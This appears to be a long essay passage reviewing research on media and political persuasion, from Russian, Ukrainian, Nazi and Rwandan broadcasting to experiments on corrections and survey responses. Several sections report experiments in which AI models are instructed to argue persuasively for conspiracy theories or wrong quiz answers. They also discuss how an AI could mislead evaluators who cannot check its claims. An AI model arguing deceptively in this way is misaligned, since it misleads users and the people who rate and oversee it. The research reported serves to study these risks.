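Russians in 1999 had less choice than American viewers, who can easily change channel to hear the other side. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied that year's Russian parliamentary election in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011). NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and it supported opposition parties. About three quarters of the population could receive it, and access depended largely on transmitters built for another purpose in Soviet times.

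Where people could receive NTV, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. In their survey of the field, DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate for opposition votes at about 8 percent. Individual viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

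These effects are many times larger than those of American campaign contact, but the government party, Unity, was only a few months old, so few Russians can have had a settled view of it. The election therefore shows what one-sided television can do when a party is new and there is little other national news, which is quite different from a contest between Democrats and Republicans.

In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) studied whether Russian television changed votes in Ukraine, where viewers knew Russia well. Russian signals cross the border, but because of the terrain, some settlements receive them clearly while their neighbours receive nothing. They compared how these places voted in the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, shortly after Russia had annexed Crimea and while it was backing separatists in eastern Ukraine.

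Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties in both elections. A survey indicated that it changed viewers' attitudes as well as bringing sympathisers to the polls. It persuaded people in places that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates, but people who were already hostile to Russia either did not change their views or turned further against it.

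The total effect of such a channel therefore depends on who lives within range. Suppose broadcasts move sympathetic voters 10 points towards Russia's side and hostile voters 5 points away from it. In a district where 70 percent of voters are sympathetic, the average shift is 5.5 points towards Russia. In a district where only 30 percent are sympathetic, the average shift is half a point away from Russia, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the broadcasts did almost nothing.

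More hours of a channel they distrusted did not win over the hostile viewers, which is good evidence that there is a limit to what long exposure can do. But that limit depended on who was speaking, and the experiment can't show how the same viewers would have responded to the same claims from a Ukrainian channel they trusted.

In Martin and Yurukoglu's model of the United States, by contrast, Fox News has its largest effects on Democrats who watch it. This result comes partly from the model's assumption that viewers' opinions always move towards the position of the channel they watch. The model therefore could not have detected Democrats whom Fox News drove further left.

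### Radio in Germany before and after 1933

German radio changed sides within weeks, which makes it an unusually good test of whether one-sided media changes votes. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues calculated how well each area could receive broadcasts. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government controlled political news on the radio and used it against its opponents. During that period, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with good reception.

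Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party began using the radio for its own campaign. In the election five weeks later, radio helped the Nazis, reversing its earlier effect. If areas with good reception had been less inclined to support the Nazis for some reason unrelated to radio, that would have been unlikely to change in five weeks.

Radio later helped the Nazi Party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and they reduced denunciations where antisemitism had historically been weak.

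Five weeks is a short exposure, and Nazi supporters were also intimidating their opponents in the streets before the March election. But intimidation would explain the difference between areas only if it was worse where radio reception was better.

### The dispute over radio in Rwanda

The radio station RTLM urged violence against the Tutsi minority before and during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimates that RTLM's broadcasts account for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the violence. This figure is a count of participants, so it is not directly comparable with a persuasion rate.

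His method relies on Rwanda's hills, because a village may have good radio reception while the next one, behind a ridge, has none. In an earlier draft of *Propaganda and Conflict*, he compared villages' radio coverage with the number of people later prosecuted for genocide. Full coverage of a village increased violence by 65 to 77 percent. The effect was smaller where more people could read, as one would expect if readers had other sources of information, though literacy goes along with many other advantages.

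The radio may have done much of this by coordinating people who already wanted to join an attack, rather than by persuading them to change their opinion of their neighbours. The published paper estimates that the broadcasts caused more militia violence indirectly, as violence spread to neighbouring villages, than directly in the villages that received them. Someone who wanted to join an attack might wait until enough others were willing, and he could learn from a broadcast that they were.

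The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the idea that radio was a main cause of the Rwandan genocide in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He examined where and when people could hear RTLM and what it broadcast, and interviewed perpetrators. The station's signal reached the country unevenly, and the timing of its most inflammatory broadcasts did not fit the spread of the killing well. Perpetrators more often cited face-to-face recruitment by other men than radio. Straus concluded that radio mattered only within a wider campaign of violence.

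Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that the two accounts may be compatible. Comparing villages measures how much radio added to the violence during the genocide, but it can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime. A 10 percent contribution from radio also leaves 90 percent of the violence to other causes.

Gordon Danning raised a different objection in 2018. A map of signal strength shows who could have listened to a station, but researchers need detailed knowledge of people's habits to judge who did. Random errors in the map usually make the effect look smaller than it was. But hills that block a signal also affect roads, trade and how easily a militia can reach a village. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure, such as distance to a main road, but not for the rest.

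This problem affects all the signal-based studies to some degree, but it is less serious for those that also have data on individual viewers, as the Russian and Ukrainian ones do. The Rwandan estimate is the least secure, and it would be unwise to base a general claim about persuasion on it.

### A newspaper that Merseyside stopped reading

In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium killed 97 Liverpool supporters. A few days later, *The Sun*, then Britain's best-selling newspaper, falsely accused Liverpool fans of robbing the dead and attacking rescuers. Readers and newsagents across Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, boycotted the paper for decades.

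*The Sun* also campaigned against the European Union during those years. The boycott had removed this message from Merseyside for reasons unrelated to Europe. In *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (2022), Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof compared changes in attitudes there with changes elsewhere in northern England. Hostility to the EU fell by roughly 10 percentage points on Merseyside relative to the other areas. The change was concentrated among working-class people, who had been the most likely to read *The Sun*, and people who grew up during the boycott.

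The study is valuable because the difference in exposure lasted so long, but it has only one affected county. Merseyside also received large EU grants from the 1990s, which might have made people there friendlier to the EU. Many former readers switched to the *Daily Mirror*, a more pro-European paper, so the 10 points may reflect both less anti-EU coverage and more pro-EU coverage. Most people had thought little about the EU in 1989, so *The Sun* was shaping opinions that were not yet settled.

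### Experiments that changed what people watched or read

Researchers can avoid many of these doubts by randomly assigning what people watch, though they can rarely do so for long. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla describe an experiment with 763 regular Fox News viewers in September 2020. They offered a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, a rival channel, and used quizzes to check that the group watched it.

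Most of these viewers were strong Republicans in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Yet after a month, they were about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail than viewers who had not received the offer, and about 13 points less likely to believe that activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. Their ratings of Donald Trump and other Republicans fell only slightly.

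The two channels had mostly covered different subjects that month, with CNN reporting heavily on the pandemic and Fox News on violent protests. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", because viewers of either channel learn a selected set of facts even if every report they see is accurate. It is much harder for viewers to allow for a story they never see than to question a claim they hear.

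When the payments stopped, the participants mostly went back to Fox News, and two months later most of the effects had faded. This experiment gives the clearest evidence that a month of one-sided news can change committed partisans' views on particular facts and issues. It also shows that this has little effect on their party loyalty.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang ran a longer experiment for *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave randomly chosen students at Beijing universities a free tool to bypass internet censorship, and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect. About half of the students who received the tool never used it, and those who did spent hardly any time on foreign news.

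Some students also received newsletters and small rewards for answering quizzes about foreign news. They began to read it regularly and continued after the rewards ended. Their knowledge and opinions then changed broadly. For example, they trusted the Chinese government less and expected slower economic growth. A researcher who had measured only the effect of offering access would have mistaken a lack of exposure to the news for resistance to persuasion.

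A third experiment suggests that a source's slant may not explain every change that follows exposure to it. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave randomly chosen households free subscriptions to either the *Washington Post*, which leans left, or the *Washington Times*, which leans right. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that the *Post* persuaded 10.9 percent of people who were not already voting Democratic to vote that way. But the *Times* also seemed to raise the Democratic vote, although that estimate was not statistically significant. Perhaps the news that autumn was bad for Republicans whichever paper reported it.

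### How large media effects and tiny campaign effects can both be true

A persuasion rate of 5 percent for a television channel is compatible with an average campaign effect of 0.13 points, because the channel has had years to influence its viewers. If a viewer watches for 100 weeks and the effects add up, an average of 0.05 points a week is enough to reach 5 points. An experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 points reliably. A week of Fox News could therefore have no detectable effect in any experiment of the size that researchers run.

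Repetition helps only if people retain some of what they heard, and some campaign effects disappear within days. Suppose a channel adds the same amount each week and viewers forget a fixed share of the accumulated effect each week. The effect then rises until the weekly gain equals the weekly loss:

**long-run effect = weekly gain ÷ share forgotten each week**

If the channel adds half a point a week and viewers forget a tenth of the total each week, the effect levels off at 5 points. If they forget half, it levels off at 1 point. Forgetting can therefore limit the effect of long exposure even when independent messages would otherwise keep adding up, as in the Bayesian example. The limit is higher for Fox News, which is on every day, than for a canvasser, who usually visits once.

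People also choose their news channel, and most of them trust it, whereas voters treat a campaign as an interested party from the start. The Ukrainian and German results suggest that trust can decide the direction of an effect as well as its size, since the same broadcasts persuaded one audience and repelled another. A trusted channel can still lose influence by slanting its coverage too far. According to Martin and Yurukoglu, Fox News was by 2008 slightly further right than the position that would have won the Republicans the most votes. If it had moved further right, it would have lost more influence through liberal viewers switching off than it gained among those who stayed.

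A campaign also can't control what else voters hear. Fox News viewers can go weeks without hearing about a story that the channel ignores, and Chinese censors can keep a story from most of the country. Omission is more powerful when no rival outlet can report the missing story, as in much of Russia in 1999. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News alone could have shifted the 2008 presidential vote by up to 16 points by choosing its slant, measured from the most it could have helped Republicans to the most it could have helped Democrats. For an owner of all three cable news channels, the range was 29 points. Both are worst cases from the same model that produced the implausible 2008 figure, so they are more useful as a rough guide to how much rivals matter than as individual estimates.

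The campaign and media results also measure slightly different things, because campaign researchers mostly looked at which candidate people chose, while some of the votes Fox News gained came from higher turnout. Natural experiments are also more likely to attract attention when they find an effect. Hewitt and colleagues could use an archive of campaign advertisements, but there is no comparable archive of regional broadcasters that includes those whose signal made no difference. The true average effect of partisan media is therefore probably smaller than the famous studies suggest.

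Even with that allowance, long exposure can probably persuade more people than campaign experiments suggest a single message can. But its effects are still limited. By DellaVigna and Kaplan's highest estimate, more than 70 percent of the viewers who were not already voting Republican were not persuaded, and a month of watching CNN barely changed what Fox News viewers thought of their own party. The larger shifts were in beliefs about particular facts, such as what Biden's election would mean for the police, and in views on subjects where people had little settled opinion, such as a party founded that autumn.

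## Do people change their minds faster on facts and unfamiliar issues?

If most people are like the Fox News viewers who watched CNN, and change their minds about particular facts more readily than about their party, the ceiling argument holds for some questions and fails for others. People might be easier to move on a question because it has low salience, meaning that they have given it little thought, or because it is about facts, which evidence can settle. A question can have one of these traits without the other. Partisans argue constantly about whether crime is rising, which is a factual question, while most voters have never considered how their state should draw its electoral districts, which is largely a question of values.

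### Treasurers, ballot measures and letters from legislators

The cleanest test of whether familiarity matters keeps the type of message the same and changes what people are deciding. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) did this in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, which covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer. For each county, they counted how many more advertisements one party aired than the other in the last two months of the campaign. They also compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which see different advertisements, because campaigns may advertise most where they expect to do well. Their surveys showed that voters know less about candidates for lower offices and have weaker opinions of them.

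Ballot measures also have no party label. Oregon voters decided twelve of them in 2008, on subjects from property tax elections to prison sentences. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, worked with a political group that mailed guides recommending how to vote. They randomly chose 500 of 700 precincts to receive the guides, then compared the official results there with those in the other 200. Most targeted households received a single guide.

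In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) had eight Democratic state legislators write to constituents who did not already share their position on an issue. A week after the letters arrived, the researchers measured people's views in an apparently unrelated telephone survey. In the first study, one legislator sent letters and the comparison group received none. In the second, the other seven sent some constituents a position with a sentence or two of justification, some a position with longer arguments, and the rest a letter that took no position.

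| Question | Message | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for president | 100 more television advertisements than the other side | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Vote for US Senate | The same | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Vote for governor | The same | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Vote for US House | The same | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| Vote for state attorney general | The same | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Vote for state treasurer | The same | 0.34 to 0.35 |
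| Vote on ballot measures | Usually one mailed guide | about 1.8 |
| Policy issue, first letter study | Letter from the voter's own legislator | 6.5 |
| Policy issues, second letter study | Letter with brief reasons | 4.5 |
| Policy issues, second letter study | Letter with longer arguments | 3.2 |

Rogers and Middleton report an average gain of 3.5 points in the margin between yes and no votes. That is about 1.8 points of vote share, because each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. The figures for letters include only people who had not already agreed with the legislator, so the effect across a whole district would be smaller.

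An extra advertisement for a treasurer candidate had more than ten times the effect of one for a presidential candidate. Weaker competition might explain part of this, since the average county had about 170 advertisements for treasurer and 2,750 for president. But there were even more for governor, about 3,570, and an extra one still had about three times the effect of a presidential one. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to matter even when candidates face a lot of rival advertising, although these counts leave out news coverage, which is much greater for presidential candidates.

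Voters were still hard to persuade when they knew little about the candidates. Sides and colleagues estimate that going from an extreme advertising disadvantage to an extreme advantage would change the presidential vote by 0.5 points and the vote for treasurer by about 1.5 points. A voter who has never heard of either candidate for treasurer can still choose by party.

The Oregon guides affected the vote on ten of the twelve measures, though the evidence for one of these, on building permits, is weak. Neither turnout nor the share of voters who left the measures blank changed, so the guides must have changed how people voted. Two measures failed by less than the guides' estimated effect, so the guides may well have decided those results.

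The guides had no detectable effect on two measures that passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. Rogers and Middleton suggest that support for these measures may have reached a ceiling. A simpler explanation is that only about a fifth of the targeted households received a guide that mentioned them. The average effect on the other ten measures was 4.2 points of margin, and a fifth of that is about 0.8 points, which the experiment was too imprecise to detect.

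Oregonians vote by post, so many may have filled in their ballots with the guide beside them. They didn't need to remember its arguments for it to affect their votes, and they might have forgotten them a week later.

The letters are weaker evidence about low salience, though their effects were larger. Broockman and Butler describe the issues, which included the minimum wage and marijuana, as salient and controversial. The legislators had also chosen positions likely to be unpopular in their districts, but voters moved towards those positions, and longer arguments did not detectably help. In the second study, the gains in agreement were not statistically significant on their own, but the brief letters had a clear effect on a scale that also counted moves from disagreement to undecided.

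These results suggest that voters deferred to someone whose judgment they trusted, rather than being persuaded by the reasons. They may also have deferred more than the table shows. In the first study, just over half of the people who were sent a letter remembered receiving one, but so did 20 percent of those who weren't sent one. If the letter influenced only the difference between the two groups, roughly 30 percent of recipients, it moved them by about 22 points.

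### Corrections rarely backfire

People sometimes argue that committed partisans respond even less to facts than to advertisements. In an experiment that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010, conservatives who read that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 American invasion became more convinced that it did. A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the false belief in this way. If such effects were common, they would be a worse obstacle than a ceiling on persuasion, because better evidence would make people less accurate.

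Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for backfire on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They used the kinds of polarised topics where backfire should be most likely, and found no correction that caused it. People generally moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their side.

Porter and Wood then tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Reading the false claim without a correction raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points. The difference may not be due to truth alone, because the fact-checks explained the evidence, while the false claims gave people much less reason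 to believe them, and some participants had probably heard the claims before.

Correcting a belief often has little effect on the political choice that seems to depend on it. During the 2016 campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood gave people fact-checks of claims that Trump had made in his convention speech and in a debate (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020). The corrections made beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not measurably change what people thought of him. This is reasonable if people had many reasons for supporting Trump and the accuracy of one statement was a minor one.

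The political scientist Alexander Coppock, who also worked on the 2016 advertising experiments, analysed many survey experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) and found that information moves opposing groups in the same direction by similar amounts. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a policy, and an article raises support by 5 points in each party. The gap between the parties is still 40 points, so looking only at the gap would miss the change in both.

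Other experiments fit this pattern. Broockman and Butler found no sign that their letters had spread opinions further apart by pushing some voters towards the legislator and others away. But Russian broadcasts in Ukraine persuaded sympathetic viewers and repelled hostile ones. People may move in the same direction only when they have no particular reason to hate the source, as is usually the case in survey experiments.

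### Arguing with people who believe in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether facts change minds, because psychologists have proposed that such beliefs meet needs, such as feeling in control, and that evidence therefore can't change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had been too general. They asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and the evidence that convinced them, then had GPT-4 Turbo respond to that evidence in conversation.

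Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. The effect appeared even among people with entrenched beliefs. A person who began at 80 on a 100-point scale and moved by the average amount would end at 64. That falls short of conversion, but it is a large change for one conversation about something people feel strongly about. The AI was also persuading people of the truth by honest means. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the claims checked as true and the rest as misleading.

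AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. That is a fall of roughly 11 percent from the starting level, about half the proportional fall in the 2024 experiments, though the participants and topics differed.

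Some participants read a list of the known facts instead of talking with the AI. The list reduced belief by only about one point, so most of the conversation's effect came from something beyond those facts. When the AI discussed the attack on Trump, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, it used less evidence than it did for older theories and more often urged caution and asked people to reflect. The treatment's effect did not reliably differ between Republicans and Democrats, although Republicans believed the theories more strongly to begin with.

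All of these experiments used AI to argue against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also tested AI that argued for them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person an AI that argued for or against it. An automated check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

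| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against the theory instead, so belief in it fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable AI that resists such instructions, but we learn little from this result about whether people could resist an AI that followed them.

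These figures compare beliefs before and after the conversation, without a control group. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier experiments in which conversations about unrelated topics hardly changed belief in conspiracy theories. They also chose people who were unsure and on average began near the middle of the scale. The results therefore don't show how easily an AI could change the mind of someone who firmly believes the moon landings were real.

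The researchers used a statistical model to sort participants by how easily an AI could persuade them, and even the most resistant quarter moved. In that group, having the AI argue for a theory rather than against it made an estimated difference of 17.5 points, compared with 39.1 in the least resistant quarter. People who trusted AI moved more, and people who used it often moved less. Party, ideology and age made no reliable difference.

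### Quiz-takers with money at stake

People might be careless about conspiracy theories because they lose nothing by being wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a reason to be careful by paying them for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, and each had two answers to choose from. Some participants worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for winning them over. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

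Participants knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 as the AI and somewhat different questions.

| Persuader | Correct when alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
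| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

When Claude argued for the wrong one of two answers, most participants still chose the right one, but they beat the 50% expected from guessing by only 5.1 percentage points. Participants who worked alone beat it by 20.2 points, so Claude's arguments eliminated about three quarters of the advantage over guessing.

Participants did become more wary. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of participants who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its correct advice did not clearly fall. After being at least 80 percent sure of a right answer that Claude had argued against, participants followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. People who know more may be more likely to catch an error and harder to persuade, which could explain part of that difference.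 But no similar drop appeared with human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues are probably right that participants were learning to distrust the AI.

### How large is the advantage of truth?

Mercier's account of vigilance implies that true claims should be easier to argue for, because good evidence exists for them and people can recognise good arguments. The conspiracy experiments showed no clear advantage for true claims when the AI could invent evidence. GPT-4o without safeguards moved people 1.5 points further towards a conspiracy theory than away from it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More recent systems varied in whether they were better at increasing belief or reducing it.

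When GPT-4o had to use accurate claims, it lowered belief in a theory by 11 points by arguing against it and raised belief by less than 5 points by arguing for it. Some of this gap arose because the AI refused to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of conversations, and often argued against it instead. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations where the AI would have followed either instruction, the advantage of arguing against the theory shrank to 3.1 points (confidence interval about 0.1 to 6.1).

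The advantage was a modest few points, and it came from a rule imposed on the speaker, not from the listener's ability to spot lies. An AI following such a rule can still mislead people by choosing true facts that look suspicious and leaving out the innocent explanation. An evaluator who checked every sentence of such an argument could still accept a false conclusion. Even without the rule, most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of a theory were accurate.

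Truth had a clearer advantage on two other measures. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people whom the AI argued out of a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those it argued into one. Some participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said whether they would share it. The share willing to post in the theory's favour fell by about 24 points after the AI argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points after an AI argued for it, with every system tested. People seem to want better grounds for repeating a claim than for believing it, though nobody published these posts.

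Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, participants whom the AI had talked into a theory then learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But this required someone who knew which claims were false and told participants straight away.

The quiz appears to show a much larger advantage for truth. Participants working alone got about 30 percent of answers wrong, and honest advice from Claude reduced that share by 12.2 percentage points, a persuasion rate of 41 percent. They got the other 70 percent right, and deceptive advice reduced that share by 15.1 points, a rate of 22 percent. By this measure, honest advice was nearly twice as effective as deceptive advice.

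But that comparison assumes that people who were right were as unsure as people who were wrong. Suppose instead that everyone either knew the answer or guessed. For 70 percent to be right, about 40 percent must have known and 60 percent guessed, half of them correctly. If Claude could not persuade anyone who knew the answer, its deceptive advice changed 15.1 of the roughly 30 points that came from correct guesses. That is 51 percent, higher than the rate for honest advice. Real participants were probably somewhere between these extremes, since some of the questions were about misconceptions that people hold confidently. The quiz results could therefore mean that people can tell a true argument from a false one when they don't know the answer, but they are just as consistent with people being protected by what they already know.

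### From the most resistant questions to the least

Together with the campaign research, these experiments suggest a rough order, starting with the questions on which people are hardest to move:

1. Facts that a person knows or can check in moments, when the persuader is arguing for the wrong answer.
2. The choice between well-known candidates in a general election.
3. The choice between little-known candidates who have party labels.
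4. Ballot measures and policies that people have thought little about.
5. Facts that a person has no practical way to check.

The evidence for ranking checkable facts first is mostly indirect. Quiz-takers who were sure of an answer stuck to it and became suspicious of the AI, but none of these experiments compared people who could look up the answer with people who couldn't. Unlike with candidates, the direction of persuasion also matters, because facts that people can check are among the hardest to mislead them about and among the easiest to correct them on.

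The comparison between well-known and little-known candidates has the best support, because it rests on the same kind of advertisement in thousands of races. The comparison between little-known candidates and ballot measures is less secure, because the messages differed. Sides and colleagues estimate that each airing in the 2012 presidential race reached 3 to 4 percent of the audience, so 100 airings amounted to three or four viewings per person. If advertisements for treasurer had similar audiences, those viewings moved the vote by about 0.35 points, while a guide, usually just one, moved votes on ballot measures by 1.8 points. A guide may simply work better than an advertisement because people can keep it beside the ballot.

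The least certain part of the list is whether beliefs about facts that people can't check are easier to change than views on unfamiliar policies. The largest effects on factual beliefs came from conversations with an AI, while the policy studies in this comparison sent their messages by post. Chen and colleagues' chatbot raised support for lower college fees by about 13 points, about as much as GPT-4o changed people's belief in conspiracy theories. The difference between the last two places on the list may therefore come mainly from the persuader rather than the type of issue.

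Evaluators answer questions from across this order, but few resemble a choice between presidential candidates. Evaluators rarely feel any loyalty to one answer, except perhaps on political topics. Judging a sum, a quotation or a short program they can run is near the top of the order, provided they check. An evaluator with two minutes for each comparison may not check, and is then no better protected than someone who couldn't. Judging a proof in an unfamiliar field, or a summary of a long report they haven't read, is near the bottom.

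Evaluators have some advantages over the quiz-takers, since they can often search the web and usually see two answers rather than hearing from one determined persuader. But the quiz-takers became wary partly because they caught the AI arguing for answers they knew were wrong. Evaluators wouldn't get that warning from an AI that was wrong only where they couldn't check.

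## Are survey answers and quality ratings formed on the spot?

The ceiling argument assumes that evaluators already have settled views about what they are rating, which might make them hard to sway even when they can't check an answer. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether most people have settled views even on the public issues covered in surveys. Some think people mostly form an answer when the interviewer asks. If that is true of opinions on taxes and foreign policy, it is probably even more true of opinions on two chatbot answers that an evaluator first saw a minute ago.

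### Answers that change between interviews

Philip Converse started the argument with *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions roughly every two years over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin. Their party loyalties were much more stable.

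Converse found that people's answers from four years earlier predicted their final answers about as well as their answers from two years earlier did. If people had been changing their minds for good reasons, the more recent answers should have been the better predictor, because there was less time to change. He concluded that some people had fixed opinions and that most of the others answered at random. If 30 percent had fixed opinions and 70 percent guessed, half of the guessers would pick the same side twice by luck, so 13 in 20 people overall would give the same answer both times.

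This account almost perfectly fit the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The account fit answers to other questions less well, and people who had raised a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers about it.

People who can talk about an issue at length don't seem to be just guessing when they answer survey questions about it. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people have too many opinions rather than none. They describe a teacher who told an interviewer in May that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher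 seems to have sincerely held both views and given whichever came to mind.

### Ten considerations and room for three

In Zaller and Feldman's model, a person's memory contains many considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side of an issue. Most people have some on each side. A question brings a few of them to mind, partly by chance, and recent thoughts are more likely to come up. The person averages these and reports the result as their opinion. This sampling is the last step in Zaller's account, after people receive and accept messages.

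Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against, and answers a survey question by going with the majority of three that come to mind at random. Favourable considerations are the majority in 80 of the 120 possible sets of three, so the person supports the policy two times in three. If they answer twice, with a fresh draw each time, the two answers match only 56 percent of the time, even though their views have not changed.

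Now suppose the person learns one more reason against the policy. If it joins the others in memory, they still support the policy 58 percent of the time. But if the question mentions the new reason, it is certain to take one of the three places. The person then supports the policy only if favourable considerations take the other two, which happens one time in three. The table compares this person with others.

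| Considerations for and against | How many come to mind | Supports the policy | Gives the same answer twice | Supports it when the question supplies a new reason against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 3 | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| 6 and 4 | 5 | 74% | 61% | 45% |
| 6 and 4 | All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 and 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Someone who remembered everything would still support the policy, by six reasons to five. The new reason affects the first person so much because it replaces one they would otherwise have remembered. In the Bayesian account, by contrast, a message moves people by adding to what they know. The first person may go back to their usual answer as soon as the question stops mentioning the new reason.

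Real surveys contain effects of this size. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73 percent said they would, presumably because fairness was now on their minds. Another group of researchers found that question order moved people with mixed feelings on an issue they cared about by an average of 19 points, and did not affect the others. But *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller 1990) varied how questions presented an issue and found that support changed in only two of the four areas tested.

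Zaller and Feldman also tried to observe the considerations directly. In 1987, just after some people answered a policy question, interviewers asked them what had gone through their minds, and questioned them again a month later. Of the people whose remarks all favoured one side, 87 to 96 percent took the same position both times, compared with 50 to 59 percent of those whose remarks were evenly split. The evenly split group had only 7 to 11 people for each question.

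People may have invented the remarks to justify the answer they had just given, which would weaken this evidence. Among participants who gave their thoughts before answering, the correlation between thoughts and answers was about 0.4, compared with 0.7 among those who gave them afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to errors in classifying the remarks.

### Stable attitudes behind noisy questions

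Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people's attitudes are stable but the survey measures them badly, so Converse was blaming the public for the faults of his questions. If a question is vague, someone with a fixed view may choose "agree" one year and "neutral" the next because neither option quite matches it.

If each answer is a fixed attitude plus a random error, and the two vary equally across people, answers from two interviews will have a correlation of only 0.5, even though nobody has changed their mind. Averaging ten questions that measure the same attitude cuts the variance of the error to a tenth and raises the correlation to 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91.

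Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many survey questions on the same broad subject, such as economic policy, and found that most people's views were stable over time. *Static stability and evolving constraint* applied a more elaborate statistical correction to surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. It also found stable preferences in many policy areas, among both politically sophisticated and unsophisticated people.

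However, averaging can't settle the dispute, because it removes random variation whatever caused it. In Zaller and Feldman's model, each person's answers vary around a lasting balance of considerations, so the person with six considerations for a policy and four against would also look very stable if researchers averaged enough of their answers.

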